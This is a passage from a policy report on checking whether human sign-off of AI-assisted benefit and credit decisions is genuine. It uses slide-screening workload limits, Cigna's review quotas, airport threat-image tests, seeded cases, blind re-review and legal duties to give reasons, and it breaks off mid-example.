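The limit of 200 slides a day had a weak basis. Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, presented the conclusions of a group that the American Society of Cytopathology had set up to study workloads. The fastest screener in the manufacturer's trial worked only 4.2 hours a day. The trial report scaled the results up to eight hours, which gave that screener an average of 230 slides a day but made no allowance for fatigue or breaks. A rival device received a limit of 170 after a trial in which none of the 12 screeners with reported data worked more than five hours. In a survey of 312 screeners, respondents typically spent five to six hours of the working day screening.

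The group also calculated how little time the limit left for looking at each slide. At 200 slides in eight hours, a screener has 144 seconds per slide. Handling the slide takes 48 seconds and computer entries take 43, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each. An agency could make the same mistake by timing its reviewers for one hour in the morning, when they are fresh, and multiplying by eight, or by counting data entry as reading time.

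A delegation cap could likewise give partial credit when a person checks only what the software selected. But under the American weights, deciding to review the whole slide triples its count, so a screener close to her limit has a reason not to. To counter this, the task force recommended that screeners fully review at least 15% of machine-assisted slides, or twice the share that turn out abnormal, whichever is higher.

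The weights also go out of date. Roberson (2012) pointed out to a federal advisory committee that the limit of 100 predated automated screening, and Birdsong (2012) asked the same committee for a way to change limits within a reasonable time when good new evidence appears. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* describes newer software that shows screeners a gallery of selected cells. A law that fixed the minutes per review for benefit claims would need updating each time an agency changed what its reviewers see.

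### What happens when screeners speed up

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tested the effect of pace. Three screeners with different levels of experience used the ThinPrep device at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for the next three. In the last two weeks, the researchers asked each to aim for a pace about 15% higher again. Colleagues rechecked all 9,667 slides.

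| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides reviewed in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Share of abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The fall in abnormal findings is unlikely to be due to chance, although the paper's counts for the individual screeners imply about 8.6% in the last phase instead of 8.3%. The rise in missed slides, from 11 to 21, is less certain because it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study also covered only three people in one laboratory, and they may have been less careful because they knew that someone would recheck their work. A second study of the same design, with three other screeners and the rival device, had similar results, with abnormal findings falling from 15.5% to 10.5% as the screeners went from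 77 to 114 slides a day.

In interviews, the screeners described how they saved the time. Two used a timer to keep up their pace. They ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them check the whole slide, and they stopped asking colleagues about difficult cases. They were sometimes unsure whether the yeast they remembered was on the current slide or one from two slides earlier. The researchers had told them the higher figure was not a quota, but they treated it as one.

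The screeners' fastest pace was only about 83 slides a day by the FDA's count, so they were missing more disease while still within the federal limit of 100. In 2011 the task force recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day by the same count and spend at most seven hours a day on smears. Several professional societies endorsed this, but the federal limit has not changed.

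Elsheikh notes that most of the misses in such studies occurred when the screener did not recognise abnormal cells in the fields that the machine had selected for her to view. Software that highlights the right line of a payslip may likewise be little help to a reviewer who has two seconds to look at it.

### How inspectors check the smear limit

CMS tells its inspectors to verify that laboratories monitor each person's slides and hours, and to ask which records show that people working at several sites stayed within the limit. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories for a professional body, told Paxton that he always recalculated the figures and had never seen a laboratory catch a breach itself. Staff checked that nobody had gone over 100 slides, but did not lower the maximum for people who had screened for only part of the day.

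*Statement of Deficiencies* (2024), a federal inspection report, cites one laboratory for having no procedures to lower the maximum number of slides for shorter workdays or to record total slides and hours. Personal limits can also be a formality, since Bredt estimated that 95 to 99% of screeners had theirs set at the maximum.

If a screener exceeded the limit, the laboratory must have all of that day's slides examined again and submit proof before it can pass the inspection. This is a good remedy for an agency too, because it helps the people whose cases the reviewer rushed, and the agency loses the time it tried to save.

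Moriarty considered workload limits one of the main reasons smear screening had improved since 1988, and more effective than testing screeners' skills. This is an informed opinion, but the 1988 law also introduced other checks, so the effect of the limits is hard to isolate.

### Four minutes per case at Cigna

The same calculation can push reviewers to work faster. Debby Day, a doctor, spent more than 16 years at Cigna deciding whether the insurer should pay for treatment. Nurses had flagged most of her cases for denial or were unsure about them, so the recommendations came from people rather than software. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report her account in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*, co-published by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

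Every month, Cigna sent more than 70 of its doctors a spreadsheet showing how many cases each had handled. In early 2022, the spreadsheet listed a handle time of four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for decisions on hospital discharge. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took, but Day and others understood them as the maximum.

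The reporters worked out the formula that the spreadsheet apparently used to score each doctor. It multiplied the number of cases of each type by the time allotted for that type, then divided the total by the hours worked. The formula exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others. A doctor who spent the whole working day clearing cases at the allotted pace would score 100%, and some doctors scored higher. Cigna said that the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate and that their formula might be too, but would not explain how.

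In October 2020, managers told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk losing her job. She said she was slow because she read patients' records and kept finding mistakes in the nurses' work. One nurse had recommended refusing a scan of a patient's neck when the injury was to the hip. She said other doctors pasted in the nurse's wording for a denial and moved on, which staff called "click and close". A second former Cigna doctor described the same practice. Day said that she and others had asked how often appeals overturned their decisions, and that nobody would tell them.

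Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said it had never heard the phrase and would not tolerate the practice. It also said it used the spreadsheet mainly to make sure it had enough doctors, and argued that pressure for speed would favour approvals because denials take longer. Both former doctors disagreed, since the nurses had already written the denial. A 2019 email casts doubt on Cigna's account of the spreadsheet, because in it Day's manager wrote that case volume was one of the factors in deciding raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna denies that it tied doctors' pay to denials or handle times.

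An enforcer calculating reviewers' capacity should not use an organisation's own average review time, because that average will be too short if reviewers already rush. At Cigna's four minutes per decision, the example agency's 25 reviewers could examine all 600,000 of its decisions, and the regulator would find nothing wrong.

The enforcer should also look for limits that managers have turned into targets. The American smear rule forbids using the limit this way, and the manufacturer's instructions for ThinPrep (Hologic, 2021) repeat that the daily maximum is only an upper limit. Day's case suggests checking performance reviews and pay criteria as well as the written policy.

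### Ways around a caseload limit

The easiest way to pad review times is to leave finished cases open. Each entry may look convincing, but together they have to fit into the working day. If the agency's 300,000 entries each showed 20 minutes, they would add up to 100,000 hours, while payroll would show only 40,000. A reviewer might keep several cases open at once to make the entries fit, so the enforcer should count each minute only once. Padding is much harder to detect where reviewers have time to spare.

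An agency can also inflate its staff list by counting supervisors, trainees or people on leave as reviewers, so that it has 63 reviewers on paper while 25 people do the work. The calculation should use the hours people spent on cases, which payroll and login records can help to check. The smear rule has the opposite problem, because supervisors and pathologists sometimes screen slides without realising that the limit applies to them too.

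Helpers who aren't counted are harder to deal with. Suppose assistants, or a second AI system, read the file and write a summary, and the reviewer signs after spending two minutes on the summary. The agency may say the case received 20 minutes of attention in total, but the assistants had no power to decide and the reviewer did not examine the case. Only time spent by someone with the authority to reach a different decision should count towards the minutes. Help with finding documents could reduce the minutes required, if the timed reviewers had the same help.

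The most effective way for an agency to evade the cap may be to choose which cases people review, which it can do without falsifying any records. If the mix of renewals, new claims and income disputes is the same across all 600,000 decisions, the agency has 240,000 renewals, and its 25 reviewers could examine every one of them in their 40,000 hours. That would double the human share from 20% to 40%, although nobody would have looked at a new claim or a disputed income. To prevent this, the law could apply the cap to each type of case separately or require the agency to select cases for human review at random.

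A caseload limit needs a daily maximum as well as an hourly one, because long shifts tire reviewers. When the first screening device came out, Moriarty heard rumours of owners not letting screeners leave until they had finished 200 slides, though she knew of no one who actually did this. A screener in that position could take as long as she needed over each slide and still be too tired to see much by the evening. At 20 minutes a case, the limits would be three cases an hour and 24 in an eight-hour day, whereas the agency's claim implies 60 a day for every reviewer.

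### Time spent is not proof of thought

Critics of caseload limits can point out that a reviewer may keep a file open for 20 minutes while thinking about something else. She may also read every page and still approve whatever the software recommended, much as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed wrong advice.

This is true, but it only limits what the calculation can prove. If reviewers lacked the time to review every case, the claim that they did is false, however sincere they were. Having enough time doesn't prove that they reviewed the cases. If a review takes 20 minutes, the caseload limit shows that at least 180,000 of the agency's 300,000 signatures were nominal, but not which ones.

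Skilled people may also need less time than the standard allows. Some laboratory directors told Bredt that certain screeners work better at higher speeds because they get into a rhythm. New York's exception allowed a higher limit for a named person whose accuracy the laboratory had documented. An agency could request the same exception for a reviewer, with evidence of that reviewer's accuracy.

To reduce the risk of accusing an agency wrongly, the regulator could use two figures. It could require enough staff for reviews of a realistic 20 minutes, but allege a false claim only if the agency lacks the staff for reviews of 10 minutes, which is generous to the agency. The example agency fails both tests. If it hired 38 more reviewers, it would pass both, and the regulator would have to examine the decisions to find out whether the extra reviewers were catching any errors.

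## Testing whether review changes outcomes

An enforcer can test whether reviewers catch the software's errors by checking how often they override it, having other people decide a sample of cases again, planting wrong recommendations among the real ones, or seeing what reviewers decide without a recommendation. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before it.

### Why a low override rate proves little

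The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject, depends on three quantities:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly change.

| | e | d | f | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewers, weaker software | 4% | 70% | 2% | 4.7% |
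| Alert reviewers, better software | 0.5% | 70% | 0.2% | 0.55% |
| Reviewers who reject cases at random | 4% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The alert reviewers catch 70% of errors with either program, but their override rate is more than eight times as high with the weaker one. A regulator who required an override rate of at least 2% would therefore penalise the agency for buying better software. Reviewers who rejected 47 cases in every 1,000 without reading them would meet the requirement.

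The override rate is more useful with an independent estimate of e. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of overrides they make, so d is at most the override rate divided by e. If the example agency's software is wrong in 4% of the 300,000 cases that people sign, it makes 12,000 errors. If reviewers override 1%, or 3,000 cases, they catch at most a quarter of those errors. The software supplier's accuracy figure is a poor basis for this calculation because it may come from easier cases than the agency handles.

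### Blind second review

In a blind second review, the reviewer gets the file as it stood before the decision and decides the case herself. She doesn't see the software's recommendation or her colleague's signed decision, because each would give her a reason to agree. If her answer differs from either one, a panel settles the case without knowing who gave which answer.

The regulator might draw 1,000 signed decisions at random and find that the software was wrong in 40 of them. If the original reviewers had corrected two of those, their catch rate was 5%. The agency can then reopen the other 38 cases and correct the errors for the people affected.

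Disagreement alone doesn't show that the original reviewer was careless, because two careful people may judge the same claim differently. The regulator can measure how often this happens by giving some files to two blind reviewers. If they disagree in 8% of cases, a similar rate of disagreement with the signed decisions is weak evidence of carelessness. The test can also miss errors, because a case doesn't go to the panel if the second reviewer makes the same mistake as the software.

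The main drawback is that errors are scarce. With only 40 errors, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Finding 200 errors would require checking about 5,000 files at an error rate of 4%, or 40,000 files at 0.5%. At 20 minutes each, checking 40,000 files would take a third of the annual working hours of the agency's 25 reviewers.

### A test with 200 wrong recommendations

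Seeded cases remove the need to search for errors, because the tester supplies them.

Over a year, the regulator places 200 wrong recommendations among the agency's real cases, and reviewers reject ten of them. The catch rate is 10 ÷ 200 = 5%. The simple margin of error that suited the audit of 400 files works badly for shares close to zero, so statisticians often use the Wilson interval instead:

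(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.05, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 3% to 9%. If real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, reviewers catch roughly 600 of the year's 12,000 errors and almost certainly no more than about 1,100.

The regulator should also plant cases in which the recommendation is correct. A reviewer who rejected 5% of all cases at random would catch about ten of the 200 errors, but she would also reject about ten of 200 correct recommendations. Review adds something only if the share of wrong recommendations rejected (d) is higher than the share of correct ones rejected (f).

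A reviewer can study a case and still overlook a mistake, so a missed error doesn't prove that the sign-off was nominal. The decision log can help distinguish the two. It might show that in 120 of the 200 cases, or 60%, the reviewer never opened the payslip that contradicted the recommendation. The auditor found no sign of review in the same share of cases. In the other 80, reviewers opened the payslip but caught only ten errors. Either some of those reviewers opened it only so that the log would record it, or they saw the evidence and deferred to the software.

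### Fictitious weapons in airport X-rays

Airport screeners have long faced a test of this kind, called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, or shows a stored image of a whole bag with a weapon inside, and the screener has to spot the threat. Cormier and Fobes evaluated the test for the American aviation authority in the 1990s.

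The EU's rules, as the European Commission (2015) set them out in a version since amended, include these requirements:

- The system gives no warning that a test image is coming, and weapons appear in varying positions.
- Where the system shows whole stored bags, the screener must not be able to see the real bags. The library must be large enough that she is unlikely to meet the same image again within 12 months.
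- After each test image, a message tells the screener whether she caught or missed it. She also gets a message if she raises an alarm when there was no test image.
- Each screener logs in with a unique identifier, and the system can store individual results for at least 12 months.
- The national authority regularly checks that the images are realistic and up to date.
- Software that clears simple bags automatically may not clear the test images.

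An agency whose software filters out easy cases would need a rule like the last one, or some seeded cases would never reach a person.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires more training for screeners who score below a secret target. TSA also uses the results to adjust the tests, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. TSA may replace an image that nearly everyone spots, and it reassesses one that screeners often miss in case it is unrealistically hard.

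GAO published no scores, partly because the data were incomplete. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent TSA no results at all. Some had switched off the test images because the software did not work with new X-ray machines. Others had older machines that could not upload results automatically, and staff had not sent the results by hand. TSA had no process for checking that every airport had reported. According to GAO, TSA issued a directive and a handbook with new procedures in October 2016. The public record therefore shows that an authority can run such tests across hundreds of workplaces, but it does not show how many weapons the screeners catch.

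### Proficiency samples in laboratories

Clinical laboratories in the United States must also test samples from an outside programme, and only the programme knows the correct results. The State of Oregon's *Proficiency Testing Requirements For Clinical Laboratories* gives the usual volume as five samples for each substance the laboratory measures, three times a year.

Most of the rules for proficiency samples are meant to stop laboratories from taking more care over them than over patient specimens. New York State's Wadsworth Center tells laboratories to test the samples the same number of times as patient specimens, with the same staff and equipment, and to rotate the samples among the staff. A laboratory may not send a proficiency sample elsewhere, even if it routinely sends patient specimens out for confirmation. It also may not discuss results with another laboratory before the deadline,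 and it can lose its federal certificate if it does.

Staff know which samples are tests because some need special preparation. The federal rule in FindLaw's *Condition* requires the analyst and the laboratory director to sign a statement that they treated the samples like patient specimens. The scheme therefore depends partly on the kind of signature that can't be relied on to enforce a delegation cap.

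Staff knowing that they are being tested is less of a problem in a laboratory than it would be in a benefits office. A badly calibrated instrument will usually give the wrong reading even when everyone knows that the sample is a test, but a reviewer who knows that a case is a test can read that file and still sign off on others without reading them. A benefits regulator could copy the laboratories' outside supplier, rotation and ban on conferring, but it would also have to hide which cases are tests.

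### Making seeded cases realistic

The software's own mistakes, such as refusals that an appeal later overturned, are the best source of seeded cases. The tester can change the names and dates and run the altered file through the current software. If the software makes the same mistake again, the recommendation is genuine. If it doesn't, the tester can recreate a typical failure, for instance by giving the software January's income when the file contains payslips for March and April.

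Two experts should then decide each case without seeing the recommendation, and the tester should drop any case they disagree on. The errors should range from a wrong figure on the first page to a contradiction between two documents, and include both wrong payments and wrong refusals.

A benefit claim is harder to fake than an X-ray image, because a careful reviewer may look beyond the file. She might phone the employer or look for the applicant in the population register, and find that neither exists. The tester could create matching register entries and staff a telephone line. It would be simpler to use only errors that a reviewer can find from the file alone, and to count an outside enquiry about the disputed fact as catching the error.

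The tester can check whether planted errors are realistic by comparing how often reviewers catch them with how often they catch real errors. Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned such a comparison for airport screeners in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image Projection*, covering false alarms as well as hits and misses. In the example agency, reviewers caught 5% of the planted errors and 5% of the real ones found by blind review, which suggests the planted errors were realistic. If reviewers had caught 60% of the planted errors but still only 5% of the real ones, the planted errors would probably have been too conspicuous.

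Someone outside the organisation being tested should approve the test material. In the United Kingdom, the defence technology company QinetiQ manages the items used for the airport images and checks companies' image libraries on behalf of the aviation regulator and the transport department, according to its own page, *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

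### Keeping real applicants out of harm's way

Each seeded case should have an invented applicant and a dummy bank account. If the tester altered the recommendation in a live claim and the reviewer missed it, a real applicant could lose her income. The system should stop the decision in a seeded case after the reviewer signs, before it sends a letter or a payment. An independent officer who holds the list of seeded cases can check every evening that no letters or payments went out for them.

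Real applicants may wait slightly longer because reviewers also spend time on seeded cases. If reviewers gave all 200 seeded cases a full 20 minutes, they would use 67 hours, or less than 0.2% of their combined working year. The agency must also exclude seeded cases from its 600,000 decisions, or careful work on them would raise its human share.

Airport screeners learn immediately when a gun on their screen was only a test image, because otherwise somebody would search the bag for it. A benefits office can wait before telling reviewers how they did on test cases. Reviewers learn more from prompt feedback, but they could then describe the case to colleagues who haven't seen it yet, so the regulator might release the results once a month and retire the cases.

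### Setting a pass mark

A regulator should not expect reviewers to catch every planted error. To set a pass mark, it can give the same cases to experienced reviewers who have plenty of time and do not see the recommendation. If these reviewers find 80% of the errors, a pass mark of 60% would allow for ordinary working conditions.

The regulator should also allow for chance, perhaps by failing an agency only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its catch rate lies below the pass mark. With 200 seeded cases and a pass mark of 60%, an agency would fail if its reviewers caught 106 or fewer. The example agency, whose reviewers caught ten, would fail under almost any pass mark.

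The same 200 cases are too few to measure any one reviewer's performance reliably. Each of the 25 reviewers gets about eight, and someone who catches 70% of errors on average would catch four or fewer of the eight about one time in five. Individual results are therefore a reasonable basis for offering training, as at airports, but not for dismissing anyone.

Results can be compared from year to year only if the test and the marking stay the same. GAO reports that pass rates in the screeners' separate annual skills test dipped in 2010 after TSA's own staff took over the marking from a contractor. Officials said the new markers were less flexible. Pass rates rose in 2015, when TSA began letting screeners rehearse the practical exercises before the scored attempt. Neither change in pass rates necessarily means that passengers were more or less safe.

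The European Commission and TSA keep their performance requirements secret because smugglers could exploit them. A benefits agency that may face a penalty should know the standard in advance, although the test cases need to stay secret.

### Hiding the recommendation

The strongest test compares decisions made with and without the recommendation. The system picks 1,000 incoming cases at random and hides the score and the proposed decision until the reviewer has decided. In another 1,000 random cases, the reviewer sees both as usual. Because the cases are assigned at random, any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce comes from the recommendation. For the example agency, the results might look like this.

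| | Recommendation visible | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer decided differently from the software | 10 (1%) | 120 (12%) |
| Median handle time | 40 seconds | 18 minutes |

Eleven in every 12 disagreements disappeared once reviewers could see the software's recommendation. This is more revealing than the gap of 11 percentage points, give or take two, because careful reviewers will mostly agree with software that is usually right, even without seeing its answer. The gap would therefore be modest even if nobody who saw the recommendation opened a file.

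Some of that influence may be good. Suppose a panel examines the 120 disagreements and finds that the software was right in 85 and the reviewer in 35. Hiding the recommendation from everyone would then make decisions worse on average. But the 35 cases show that these reviewers can recognise the software's errors when they decide for themselves. When they could see the recommendation, they changed only ten decisions in total, so they must have approved most such errors.

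The handle times are harder to excuse, because reviewers had the same help finding documents in both groups. One group lacked only the score and the proposed decision, and its typical case took 27 times as long.

This test uses real applicants, with the AI's recommendation hidden from reviewers in some cases, and doesn't require anyone to settle the right answer in advance. To protect applicants, the system can hold any decision that differs from the hidden recommendation until the panel has looked at it. Reviewers know when the recommendation is missing, so those cases are evidence of what they are able to do. Their normal behavior has to be judged from the cases where they can see the recommendation.

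### How an organisation could game the tests

Override rates are the easiest measure to manipulate. A manager can tell each reviewer to reject 5% of recommendations, and reviewers can meet the quota by moving a start date by one day or by rejecting sound recommendations at random. Random rejections would hurt applicants, but a regulator can detect them by checking whether the overrides were right. If the software errs in 4% of cases, about 96% of random rejections will be wrong, compared with about 41% of overrides by the alert reviewers in the earlier example, who had weaker software.

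The agency could undermine a blind second review by revealing the original decision, perhaps through a note in the file, or by choosing reviewers who are reluctant to embarrass colleagues. The regulator should therefore supply the reviewers and copy the files before anyone decides the cases.

The main threat to seeded cases is that someone tips off the reviewers. TSA also runs covert tests in which people try to carry prohibited items through security. In 2015, a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports that had previously used local testers. Screeners did worse against the contractor, so the earlier pass rates were probably too high. TSA officials suspected that local tests had not stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted, staff had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise. The gap narrowed after TSA discussed the findings with the airports, which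 suggests that outside checks can also improve a local programme.

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to test their reviewers with planted flaws, but warn that such tests probably overstate everyday performance because people behave differently when they suspect a test. In a benefits office, some suspicion is useful, because reviewers have a reason to read every case if they know that any of them might be a test but cannot tell which.

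An agency could also identify seeded cases without a leaked list. If the tester replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one, the agency could run the file through its software again and flag any mismatch. This is another reason to use recommendations that the software itself produced. Seeded cases may also disappear, as the airport data did, so the regulator should count a missing case as a missed error.

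When the recommendation is hidden, reviewers might look it up in another system or ask a colleague. Access records can reveal lookups, and unusually high agreement in the hidden group may point to either. The agency could also narrow the difference in handle times by telling reviewers to leave ordinary cases open for longer, but the extra minutes would have to fit into the working day.

The test that is hardest to game combines seeded cases supplied by the regulator, a random sample of cases with the recommendation hidden, and a panel that checks the disagreements. Reviewers who made token overrides would raise their catch rate only by also rejecting correct recommendations. Leaking the list of seeded cases would improve scores on those cases but not the comparison between visible and hidden recommendations. Coaching reviewers to take special care when the recommendation is hidden would make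 that comparison look worse, because they would seem even more careless on ordinary cases.

Deciding 1,000 cases without a recommendation takes about 333 hours at 20 minutes each. An agency may object that this is too long, but its reviewers should have spent that much time on the same cases already if they were reading the files.

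## Requiring reasons for each decision

A regulator has to organise blind reviews and seeded cases. A reason-giving duty, a legal duty to explain a decision to the person it affects, instead involves that person, who already knows the facts and has a motive to check them.

Requiring reasons should discourage nominal sign-off in two ways. A reviewer who must write "your April payslip shows €1,510" has to find the April payslip. If the payslip shows €1,150, the applicant can use it as evidence in an appeal. A reviewer can write "your income is too high" without reading anything, and that reason gives the applicant little to dispute. The requirement therefore helps only if reasons must be specific to the case and true.

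Applicants can't be relied on to catch every false reason. People who get what they asked for have no motive to complain, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a denial. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five did not know that they could ask for a person to intervene in an automated decision, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

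### Explaining the recommendation and explaining the agreement

When a reviewer approves a recommended refusal, an explanation can cover why the software recommended it, why the reviewer agreed, or both. For example, the software might have recommended refusal because the recorded income was above the limit, and the reviewer might have agreed because she checked that figure against the payslips and found it correct. Only her reason is evidence that she reviewed the case, because the software can generate its explanation without anyone reading the file.

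Most legal duties require only an explanation of the recommendation. How much a reviewer must be able to explain is less settled. Organisations raised this question in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation on human intervention, according to its summary of the responses (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, 2025).

### Credit refusals in the United States

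Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, Regulation B, they must send an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

The reasons have to match the way the lender reached its decision. The official commentary on the Federal Reserve website distinguishes these situations:

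- If a credit score decided the application, the reasons must be factors that the system scored.
- If a person decided it, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that this person "actually reviewed".
- If the lender uses both, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey band and a person then refuses the loan, they must come from both stages.

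The rule for decisions by a person is close to a test of whether that person actually reviewed the case. The loan officer who refused an applicant with a score of 41 without opening the file reviewed no factors in the applicant's record, so an American lender could not truthfully list any on her behalf. It would have to give the factors behind the score, and so in effect admit that the score decided the application. If it wrote "insufficient income" as her own finding, the notice would be false, and the record of which files she opened could prove it.

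The notice can still be uninformative. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The duty also doesn't require a person to review the decision, so a lender can automate the refusal and comply by accurately listing the factors it scored.

The CFPB issued two circulars on how the duty applies to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders owe applicants accurate reasons even when their models are too complex for them to understand fully. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed the checklist of reasons on the official sample form, a common source of boilerplate. A lender may not tick the nearest reason if it isn't the real one. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough.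 If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to name something like the type of shop.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. In its notice, the CFPB called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The legal duty remains, because the circulars never bound lenders and the rule against ticking the nearest reason comes from Regulation B. Lenders and examiners mainly lost the circulars' worked examples, which had made it harder to argue that a vague reason was specific enough.

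### European duties to explain

In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the court considered what a person affected by such a decision may find out about it. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

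The court required an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, adds that simply handing over an algorithm is not enough, but that telling her how different data would have changed the result could help. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

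An auditor can check this kind of explanation. If the agency claims that an extra €200 of monthly income would have changed the result, she can enter the higher income and run the software again. A human reviewer's stated reasons are harder to verify because the auditor can't rerun the reviewer's judgment in the same way.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions on 21 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two levels of explanation. Organisations should always give a general account of how they make these decisions, usually beforehand. On request, they should also explain the individual decision, including the personal data they used, the weight of each factor and intermediate results such as scores. They should avoid words like "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam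 court found unclear.

As PPC Land reports, the draft contrasts a bad explanation, "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1", with a plain statement that the loan amount mattered most. It also describes a man in Finland whose loan application a lender rejected automatically. When he asked why, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language. He probably would not have learned this from a general description of the credit model.

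The authority planned to publish final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. The British draft takes a similar position. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls for "decision-specific information about the actual outcome", and repeating the privacy notice is not enough. People should learn which aspects of their case influenced the decision, so they can judge whether to contest it.

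The European judgment and both drafts concern decisions that are solely automated, so an organisation that presents a nominal sign-off as genuine review also escapes these duties to explain.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly closes this gap because it also covers decisions that a person signed. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for benefits, credit and hiring. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of one of these systems, the person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

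A truthful account of the system's role would have to mention that the reviewer followed the recommendation without opening the file. However, the organisation writes that account, and Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't expressly require the reviewer's own reasons for agreeing. The Act's requirement that organisations keep logs only applies from December 2027, and without logs it will also be hard to check what happened in an old case.

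### Whether giving reasons makes people more careful

Debby Day has said that doctors at Cigna pasted in nurses' wording. If she is right, people can be required to give reasons for their decisions and still review almost nothing. Her account doesn't show how common this practice is.

Experiments on accountability give some grounds for optimism. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people working with an automated aid showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a simulator study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found no significant improvement when they made some of the pilots accountable for their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

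Neither experiment tested a benefits clerk who has to type two sentences to justify a decision, but together they suggest that requiring reasons helps when the reviewer expects someone to care whether they are right. If nobody reads the reasons, writing them is likely to become another routine step.

Requiring reasons only when people depart from a system's recommendation may even increase deference. Clerks in Polish job centres had to justify a decision only if they changed the computer's recommendation, which gave those with little time an incentive to accept it. Nobody has measured the separate effect of this rule.

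### When software writes the reasons

A specific reason has been useful evidence of review because it was hard to write without reading the file. If a reviewer needs three minutes to write a reason after each review, the example agency's 300,000 human decisions would require 15,000 hours of writing, more than a third of its reviewers' combined working hours for the year. A language model, an AI that generates text, can write a fluent, specific reason from each file in seconds. This would save the agency most of those hours, but a reviewer could approve the text without opening the file.

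The loss of evidence can be calculated. Let *r* be the share of signed decisions that reviewers genuinely reviewed. Let *a* be the share of those reviews that come with a specific reason, and *b* the share of nominal sign-offs that do. When an auditor finds a specific reason, the probability that somebody reviewed the case is:

r × a ÷ (r × a + (1 − r) × b)

The audit of 400 files suggested that people genuinely review about 40% of decisions (*r*). If they give a specific reason for 95% of the decisions they review (*a*) and 10% of those they don't (*b*), a specific reason raises the probability of genuine review to about 86%. If a language model writes reasons for everyone and *b* also rises to 95%, the probability falls back to 40%, and even a well-written reason doesn't help the auditor tell whether the person reviewed the decision.

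A machine-written reason may not explain why the system made its recommendation. Under the Dutch draft, PPC Land reports, a language model's description of itself is not a valid explanation of an automated decision. If someone asks a model for the square root of 9, it may answer "3" and add that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but does not show how the model produced it. Similarly, a benefits agency's model could write a plausible justification for a refusal that the scoring software recommended for some other reason.

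A complete ban on machine-written letters would be hard to enforce, and many applicants would understand these letters better than ones full of official jargon. Software could therefore draft the letter to the applicant, but the reviewer should give her reason for agreeing in a separate note, in her own words. She could still have software write the note, so an auditor needs ways to test whether the reasoning is hers.

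### Two refusal letters

The example agency refuses two claims for a benefit with a monthly income limit of €1,400. A reviewer signed each of the following letters.

> **Letter A.** We have considered your claim and the evidence you sent. Your income is above the limit for this benefit, so we cannot pay it.

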